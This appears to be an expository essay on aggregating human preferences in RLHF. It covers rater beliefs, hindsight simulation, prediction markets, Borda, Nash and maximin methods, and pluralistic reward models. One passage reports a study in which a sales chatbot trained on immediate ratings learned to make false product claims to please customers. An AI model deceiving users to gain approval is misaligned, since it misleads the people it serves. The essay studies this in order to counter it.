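Participants tried each plan only about seven times on average, so the researchers must sometimes have misjudged which plan was more helpful. These errors would pull the agreement figures towards 50%. But participants were about as fast and accurate with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, and this result doesn't depend on judging which plan was better overall. It also suggests the mismatch didn't arise because different plans suited different people.

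### Beliefs about what the model can do

Raters may also disagree about means because they have different beliefs about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. Two raters may both want the car to arrive quickly and safely. The one who expects it to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and the one who expects it to make mistakes will prefer the longer road. If the first rater is wrong, training on that rater's choice could send the car over the cliff.

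Dandekar and colleagues therefore propose a model in which a rater judges each action on the assumption that the agent will then behave as the rater expects, not as well as possible. A rater's belief about the agent's behavior is ideal if it leads to the best policy the agent could learn from the available comparisons. They prove that if a rater's estimate of one action's worth differs from the ideal by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 could lower that total by up to 10. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and never choose at random, and that training follows all their choices.

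Dandekar and colleagues then tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent on a seven-by-seven grid, with a reward of 200 for the goal and a penalty of 200 for two cliff cells. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the raters had a belief about how large that share was. The table shows the average return after training.

| Random moves raters expected | Agent made 0% | Agent made 10% | Agent made 30% | Agent made 50% |
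|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the agent made 10% of its moves at random, though, it did better with raters who expected no random moves. Among wrong beliefs, those closer to the truth didn't always give better results. When half of the moves were random, the agent did worse with raters who expected 10% than with raters who expected none.

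Real people's choices also seem to depend on what they think an AI can do. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw neither video. Everyone then chose between a faster and a more cautious clip in each pair, all showing legal driving. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group that saw neither video didn't differ significantly from either other group.

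The crash video lowered people's opinion of the car, according to their written comments. But it may also have made them care more about safety by reminding them what a crash looks like. If so, part of the effect came from a change in what they wanted. Asking participants how likely the car was to crash would have helped separate the two explanations.

The same thing could happen with chatbots. A rater who thinks a model often invents medical facts may prefer a reply that just tells the user to see a doctor, while another who trusts the model may prefer a detailed answer. A developer could easily mistake this for a disagreement about how much safety matters. The first rater's choices would also become outdated if the model improved. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a model's known limitations, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour while they rate. Telling raters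 about limitations works only if they can understand what the limitations imply. Showing them the latest behaviour requires the developer to keep collecting new choices during training.

### Learning the end and working out the means

A more general remedy is to combine raters' ends with better predictions. In the expected-utility formula, U(o) would come from the raters and P(o | a, s) from trials, experts or a model.

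Suppose trials showed that a ban would have a 0.6 probability of cutting phone use, and we applied this figure to everyone on the original phone panel. The expected gain in learning for raters 2 and 4 would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. They value the lost freedom at only 4, so response A would suit them both. Response B would still suit rater 1, who doubts that phones do harm, and rater 3, who values the lost freedom at 9. The panel would be tied instead of favoring B by 3 to 1. If the probability were 0.4, the gain would be 3.6 and B would suit all four raters. The predictions therefore need to be accurate, because even a modest error could change which response suits half the panel.

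When trials conflict, the developer could reward responses that help the school find out for itself. For example, a response might suggest banning phones in half of the classes for a term and comparing the results.

This approach also requires knowing raters' ends. Interviews and conditional questions can help, but Marklund and colleagues warn that separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult, and the three-state example shows that a small error can matter. A developer could check whether the trained model conflates the two by telling it that a school has already tried a ban and pupils used their phones just as much. A model that aims to improve pupils' learning should suggest something else, while one that has learned to favour bans may recommend another ban.

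Letting a model choose the means is also risky. It might recommend searching pupils' bags every morning or installing spyware on their phones, which raters would have rejected if asked. Raters' choices between means show which side effects they dislike, and a short list of ends could leave this out. Raters should therefore still be able to reject a means the model proposes.

### Rating after the outcome

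Another option is to have raters wait until they know what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a cheaper version in which a language model simulates the outcome. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features. The method works as follows:

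1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something.
2. Another model, called the world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
3. The customer compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons.

Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated customers' judgments and scored the customers' purchases. A purchase scored −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. When customers judged the chatbot before learning the outcome, training raised their average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as saying that two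 televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers judged it after learning the outcome, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the purchase score was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues also had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. Ratings were from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
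| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so their immediate ratings would not have shown which one gave better advice. This is a good test of judgements about means because participants had been told what to look for.

The world model doesn't need to be perfect. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model instead of a much larger one, the purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They explain that a chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but this doesn't change what the world model predicts about the product.

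This protects against flattery but not against shared mistakes. A list of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody has a similar list for the effects of school policies. If the world model wrongly predicted that phone bans always work, it would show every rater a successful ban, and the raters would reward responses that recommend one. Liang and colleagues say that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex processes with many stages.

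Real outcomes avoid this problem but can be slow and expensive to collect. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their study of 300 short questions, and the effects of a phone ban might take years to appear. A single outcome can also mislead, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. A developer could simulate many outcomes for each response and show raters how often each outcome occurs. For code that either passes its tests or fails, using the real result makes more sense.

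### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

For slower outcomes, a developer could pay people to predict them accurately. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2000), proposes a form of government based on this idea, called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Under the basic rule in Hanson's manifesto *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would increase expected welfare.

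Suppose people agree that a school's exam pass rate is what matters. In one market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays £1 multiplied by the future pass rate, but all trades are cancelled if the school doesn't ban phones. A second market is the same, except that trades are cancelled if the school does ban phones. If the price is 64p in the first market and 61p in the second, traders expect the pass rate to be three percentage points higher with a ban.

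Markets have a good record at forecasting. Hanson cites research in which they were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. People who know little have a reason to stay out, since they would probably lose money. However, predicting an election's winner is different from predicting a policy's effects, so this is only indirect evidence that markets would choose good policies.

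A developer couldn't run a market for every response. Hanson's proposal has a similar problem with decisions too small to noticeably affect national welfare, such as whether to build a stadium, so he suggests betting on a general policy for all stadiums. A developer could likewise run a market on whether a model should generally recommend phone bans to schools that ask.

The price difference may not reflect the effect of the decision. Hanson gives the example of a company board that knows more than traders and must decide whether to keep its chief executive. If the board tends to keep executives when business is going well, the shares will be worth more on condition that the executive stays, even if replacing the executive would help. Hanson suggests letting insiders trade, or having the market make the decision within a short, fixed period. Similarly, well-run schools might be more likely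 to ban phones and would have higher pass rates anyway. Choosing some schools by lottery and settling bets only on those would avoid this.

The measure of success can also be a problem. Hanson acknowledges that markets would favour policies that raise measured welfare without raising real welfare, such as entering only the strongest pupils for exams. He thinks this is manageable, and recommends including everything important in the measure even if the data are rough. For example, independent commissions could rank city centres by beauty. Doing this for a chatbot would mean settling a disagreement about ends, namely how much pass rates, friendships and pupils' freedom each count.

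People could also use the definition of welfare to get the policy they want. If representatives wanted a road, they could define welfare to include a large bonus for building it, and traders would have to predict that the road would raise welfare. Hanson would let courts reject such definitions. But he allows welfare to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so a court would have to decide whether people valued the road for its own sake.

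### Means that people also value in themselves

People often value fair procedure both as a means and as an end. Suppose a head teacher could announce a phone ban immediately or consult pupils first. A rater may favour consultation because pupils are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, and also because they deserve a say. If a trial showed that consultation made no difference to compliance, only the first reason would disappear, but a developer who looked only at outcomes would discard the second too. Balepur and colleagues similarly worry that training only on what helps people could have a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect.

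The developer can account for the value a rater places on an action itself by letting the worth of an outcome depend on the action that led to it, replacing U(o) with U(a, o). Suppose an immediate ban would regain learning worth 8.1, and a ban after consultation would regain learning worth 7.6 because it would start later. If a rater values consultation itself at 1, the second option is worth 8.6 and the rater should prefer it. If the delay reduced the value of regained learning by more than 1, the rater should prefer the immediate ban.

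The figure of 1 must leave out any benefits the rater expects consultation to bring, or the developer will count them twice. The developer could ask raters how much learning they would give up to have consultation if it made no difference to how well the ban worked. But some raters may not accept the assumption, and others may claim to value a policy in itself to protect it from evidence that it doesn't work. The developer could also ask whether the school should consult pupils before lifting a ban. Someone who values fair procedure for its own sake should say yes whether or not they support the ban.

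Rewarding a procedure for its own sake could recreate the trap in the three-state example. If an AI agent managing a school's phone policy were rewarded for each consultation, it might earn more by consulting pupils forever than by deciding. The developer could prevent this by giving the reward only once per decision, after the agent has made it.

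## How should disagreements about ends be combined?

Raters 3 and 4 agree about phones and about what a ban would do, but Rater 3 puts more value on pupils' freedom. A developer therefore can't use a trial or forecast to decide which of them to follow. If there is no right answer to discover, the developer can't defend a rule for combining their values as the most accurate one, and has to argue instead that the rule treats people fairly or that the people who chose it had the right to choose.

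Moral realists hold that moral questions have right answers, so they would say that one of these raters may be mistaken. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and a realist would say that the few who condemned it were right. On this view, dissent about ends is evidence about the right answer, as dissent about algebra is, and the developer should investigate it before letting the majority overrule it. But while a developer can check raters' algebra against an answer key, any answer key for moral questions would itself be disputed. A developer who accepts realism therefore still needs an interim rule that both sides can tolerate, and has an extra reason to keep minority views on record.

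### Three rules and three winners

Suppose 100 raters agree on every fact and effect and compare three responses about phones. Response A recommends an all-day ban, B recommends no ban, and C recommends a ban during lessons only. The table shows what each response is worth to them.

| | A: all-day ban | B: no ban | C: lessons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 raters who put attainment first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
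| 40 raters who put freedom first | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Worst result for either group | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Majority voting picks A, because 60 of the 100 raters like it best. B has the highest average rating. Maximin picks C, because it chooses the option that makes the worst result for any group as good as possible.

Majority voting uses only the order of each person's preferences, not how much they care, so 60 raters with a mild preference can outvote 40 who would lose a great deal.

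Averaging weighs one group's losses against the other's gains. Moving from A to B gives the first group a total loss of 60 × 0.5 = 30 and the second group a total gain of 40 × 1 = 40, so B has the higher average. This comparison makes sense only if a unit of worth means the same for both groups. One convention is to rescale everyone's numbers so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. The first group's numbers then become 1, 0 and 0.2, and A has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4 for B. The convention assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which no record of choices could confirm.

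Maximin compares how well off people are. If the first group were 0.3 better off whatever the school did, the worst result for B would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and maximin would pick B instead of C. The order of the averages would stay the same.

The theorems that support a weighted sum of people's values don't remove these difficulties, because they don't determine the weights. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that some comparisons are easy, for example that one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience at wearing a mask. But they argue that any such comparison needs an ethical justification, which utility theory alone can't provide.

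### What pooled training does by default

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to raters' pooled choices has already adopted a rule for combining their ends. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

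The social choice survey by Halpern and colleagues traces the mathematics back to a 1929 paper on tournaments and explains why the result holds. Training adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the responses in the same order as the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward.

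If the 100 raters always choose the response that is worth more to them, A beats both others by 60 to 40 and has a Borda count of 0.6. C loses to A but beats B, so its count is 0.5. B loses to both and gets 0.4. Pooled training therefore ranks B last, although B has the highest average worth. Training on majority labels gives the same order here, but it ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win.

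The result changes if raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the numbers in the table. Most choices are then close to 50–50, but B comes first, with a count of 0.52 against 0.49 for each of the others. Weak preferences produce more even splits than strong ones, so the pooled data contain some information about strength. This helps only if preference strength affects every rater's choices in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, however many a developer collects.

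Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on customers' choices, the chatbot mentions the grants less often. This is slightly better for most customers and much worse for the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the opposite policy, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could also be dangerous.

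The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose the model had written two more versions of B that everyone thought slightly worse than the original. B would beat both by 100 to 0, and its count would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, overtaking A, even though nobody had changed their mind about phones. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, Borda can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head, as A still does here. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar responses must be to count as close.

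Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 40 raters who want no ban claimed to prefer C to B, C's count would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and C would win. Those raters would then get a response worth 0.6 to them instead of 0.

An advantage of Borda is that it tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over divisive ones. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Real reward models may not follow Borda closely, because they use the same parameters to score every response. According to Halpern and colleagues, this can lead a model to rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

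The survey also covers Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a single reward. It looks for a model whose responses raters prefer as often as possible when compared with those of the strongest rival model. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the method chooses it. If majority preferences form a cycle, as with the three equally popular rankings of phone bans described earlier, it gives each response a probability, which is one third in that example.

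Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than standard training. Suppose every response is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater, and let η measure how decisively raters choose. When η is large, the best achievable average value across raters can be at least η times what standard training achieves, but it is at most about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves. No rule can guarantee a smaller ratio from one anonymous comparison per rater. Nash learning isn't better in every case, though. With fully decisive raters, it would still choose A over B in the phone example.

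### Protecting the group that does worst

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train for maximin directly. They start with several reward models, assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrain each model on its raters' choices, and repeat. Then, at each step of training the language model, they find the group of raters with the lowest expected reward and adjust the language model to raise that reward.

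In their experiments, a single reward model served a minority group badly. When the two groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%.

| Training method | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
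|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Each win rate is how often a trained model's answers beat the original model's by that group's standards. Maximin helped the second group without hurting the first. However, GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, and with only 50 test prompts, each figure could be off by several points. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A review can be both, so satisfying both groups was easier there than it would be with phone bans.

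When ends really conflict, applying maximin requires knowing which group is worse off, and choices don't show this. A Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between rewards, so comparing the rewards of two separately trained models gives little evidence of which group is doing worse unless the developer puts them on a common scale by some other means. Halpern and colleagues report that rules that favour broad appeal require more than one comparison per rater, and that two can be enough under certain conditions.

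Maximin also ignores a group's size. If only one rater in 100 put freedom first, it would still pick C, and the other 99 would each lose 0.4 compared with A. A small group could exploit this by claiming that every response except its favourite would be terrible. A developer could limit the problem by using maximin only for serious harms, where most people accept that the worst result should count for more.

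### Matching the split among raters

Another option is to preserve the disagreement instead of picking one winner. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, then models with 60% of the total weight should score A above B, and the same should hold for every other pair. Halpern and colleagues call this pairwise calibration. For the phone example, two models are enough, one for each group, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

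The method doesn't require data on who made each choice. It trains the first model on the share of raters who chose each response. It then trains the next model on the remaining errors, readjusts the weights, and repeats. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on how much error a developer will accept, not on the number of raters. They also prove that dropping models that represent extreme views reduces accuracy only slightly.

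On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sets of two to four models matched the raters' split better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. Such a model is fairly easy to beat, since it is off by half on every pair where the raters split evenly. The models in each set ranked new responses differently, so they weren't copies of one another.

But they may not correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same splits. The method also treats all disagreement alike, so it would preserve a mistake about the Sieve of Eratosthenes along with a difference in values. A developer should first correct beliefs about facts and means, then match the remaining split.

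The developer must still decide how to use the set. They could pick a model at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. In the phone example, users would get A 60% and B 40% of the time, regardless of what they wanted, and the average worth would be 0.64, lower than if everyone got B. Random choice is more useful for creative work, where it keeps a model from repeating itself. Halpern and colleagues also suggest choosing the model that fits a user's stated preferences, or showing answers from all of them.

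### Personal settings and balanced answers

If each user could get the response that suited them best, everyone in the phone example would get one worth 1. The chatbot for college applicants could also serve both groups by asking about family income. According to the social choice survey, developers can't train a separate model for each user, but they can use a few choices to estimate a user's position on a small number of shared dimensions.

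Personalisation works best when the response affects only the user. A head teacher who puts attainment first may welcome advice to ban phones all day, but the pupils would have to follow the ban. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let people align separate AI systems with their own goals where this does little harm to others, and look for shared limits where it does more. Personalisation also risks confirming what users already think, which is partly why Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small.

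A response can also present several positions. It could say that an all-day ban would probably raise attainment most, that it would restrict pupils' freedom most, and that people who accept both points still disagree about whether attainment or freedom matters more. That would give both groups accurate information and leave the decision to the school. But any such response includes some positions, leaves out others and puts one first, and those choices can favour a side. Halpern and colleagues recommend neutral answers, or sometimes refusals, on highly contested subjects, but warn that apparent neutrality can hide a bias.

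Balanced answers also don't help when a model has to act. An AI agent writing a school's phone rules can describe three policies but put only one into effect.

### Does keeping disagreement improve a model?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases.

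Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. The paper reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. The regression results in an extended version (2025) show that the 18% is a difference in odds, so the ratings themselves differed by less. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals, and Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants. Neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings.

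Ali and colleagues then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven language models on them, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

| How they combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

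Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That is probably right, but averaging the ratings did almost as well, and it gives each response a single label, as majority voting does. The benefit may therefore come from counting the minority's ratings rather than from showing the model that people disagreed. The poor result for unanimous cases may be largely due to a lack of data, since only about 260 of the 1,761 responses would have qualified.

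The choice of raters mattered less. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by only 0.035.

These ratings are weak evidence about how to combine ends. Participants read a definition of toxicity as language that shows "rudeness, disrespect, threats, or attacks" on particular groups, and judged whether a response fitted it. One response wished a violent death on a man who had killed a child. Two raters could disagree about whether this is toxic because they read the definition differently, even if neither wants a chatbot to talk that way. They could also agree that it is toxic but disagree about whether a chatbot should ever say it, and only this second disagreement is clearly about ends. Ratings of emotional awareness are even less about ends, because participants were judging whether a model identified the user's emotions correctly.

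Toxicity ratings are partly about ends, since people disagree about when bluntness becomes disrespect. But the experiment scored less toxicity as better for everyone, so its results can't show whether any method treated the groups more fairly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about ratings of toxicity and harm, which they see as judgements of whether something meets a standard. If most raters fail to notice a certain kind of insult, counting everyone equally will produce a model that repeats it. They suggest giving more weight to the people an insult targets, both because this is fairer and because those people often know more about the insult's effects. The second reason would apply even if every rater had the same ends.

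### Preserving variation or agreeing on norms

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve human variation as an end in itself (Kant's "Selbstzweck"), whether or not it improves a model. They say researchers first treated disagreement between raters as noise, then as a signal that could improve performance, and should now treat it as an expression of people's different values. They ask developers to recruit raters who reflect the population, publish each rater's judgements, and collect ratings and corrections as well as choices between pairs.

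They exclude plain errors, such as a misread instruction, but much of the remaining variation isn't about values either. One of their examples is a pair of answers on whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer says no and the other says the question is open. Raters who prefer different answers may disagree about minds or about how confident a chatbot should sound. If this kind of variation were valuable in itself, people would lose something whenever they learned more and came to agree.

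The argument is more convincing for keeping records of disagreement than for deciding what a model should say. Keeping each rater's judgement takes little effort, and it lets a developer sort the disagreements later or correct sorting mistakes. But a model that reproduces every disagreement would also reproduce false beliefs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target of training. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what someone cares about. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure enjoyment, but it leaves out the writers, who might reasonably have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train each kind of AI system to follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects.

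They argue that people can agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Raters 3 and 4 will probably never agree on how much freedom is worth. But both might accept that a chatbot should describe the effects of a ban accurately, acknowledge each policy's drawbacks, and help the school apply its own priorities. Different companies and governments can also all gain from norms, whereas few of them would build a system that served everyone's preferences impartially.

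One objection is that people may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a developer could use the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, and that parties have a strong interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. That interest could plausibly lead to agreement on minimum safety standards. But relying on a predicted agreement gives a lot of power to whoever predicts it, and a company could easily predict one that suits its interests. Moral graphs and similar methods at least use people's own answers. Even a real agreement can be unfair if one side could walk away without losing much and the other couldn't.

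Norms also leave some choices open. A norm that an AI agent must respect both learning and freedom doesn't determine which phone policy it should adopt, so someone still has to choose between A, B and C. A representative panel with the authority to settle the matter could decide whether to use a majority, an average or maximin before anyone had worked out which policy each rule favoured. Its members would then find it harder to pick the rule that gave them the policy they wanted.
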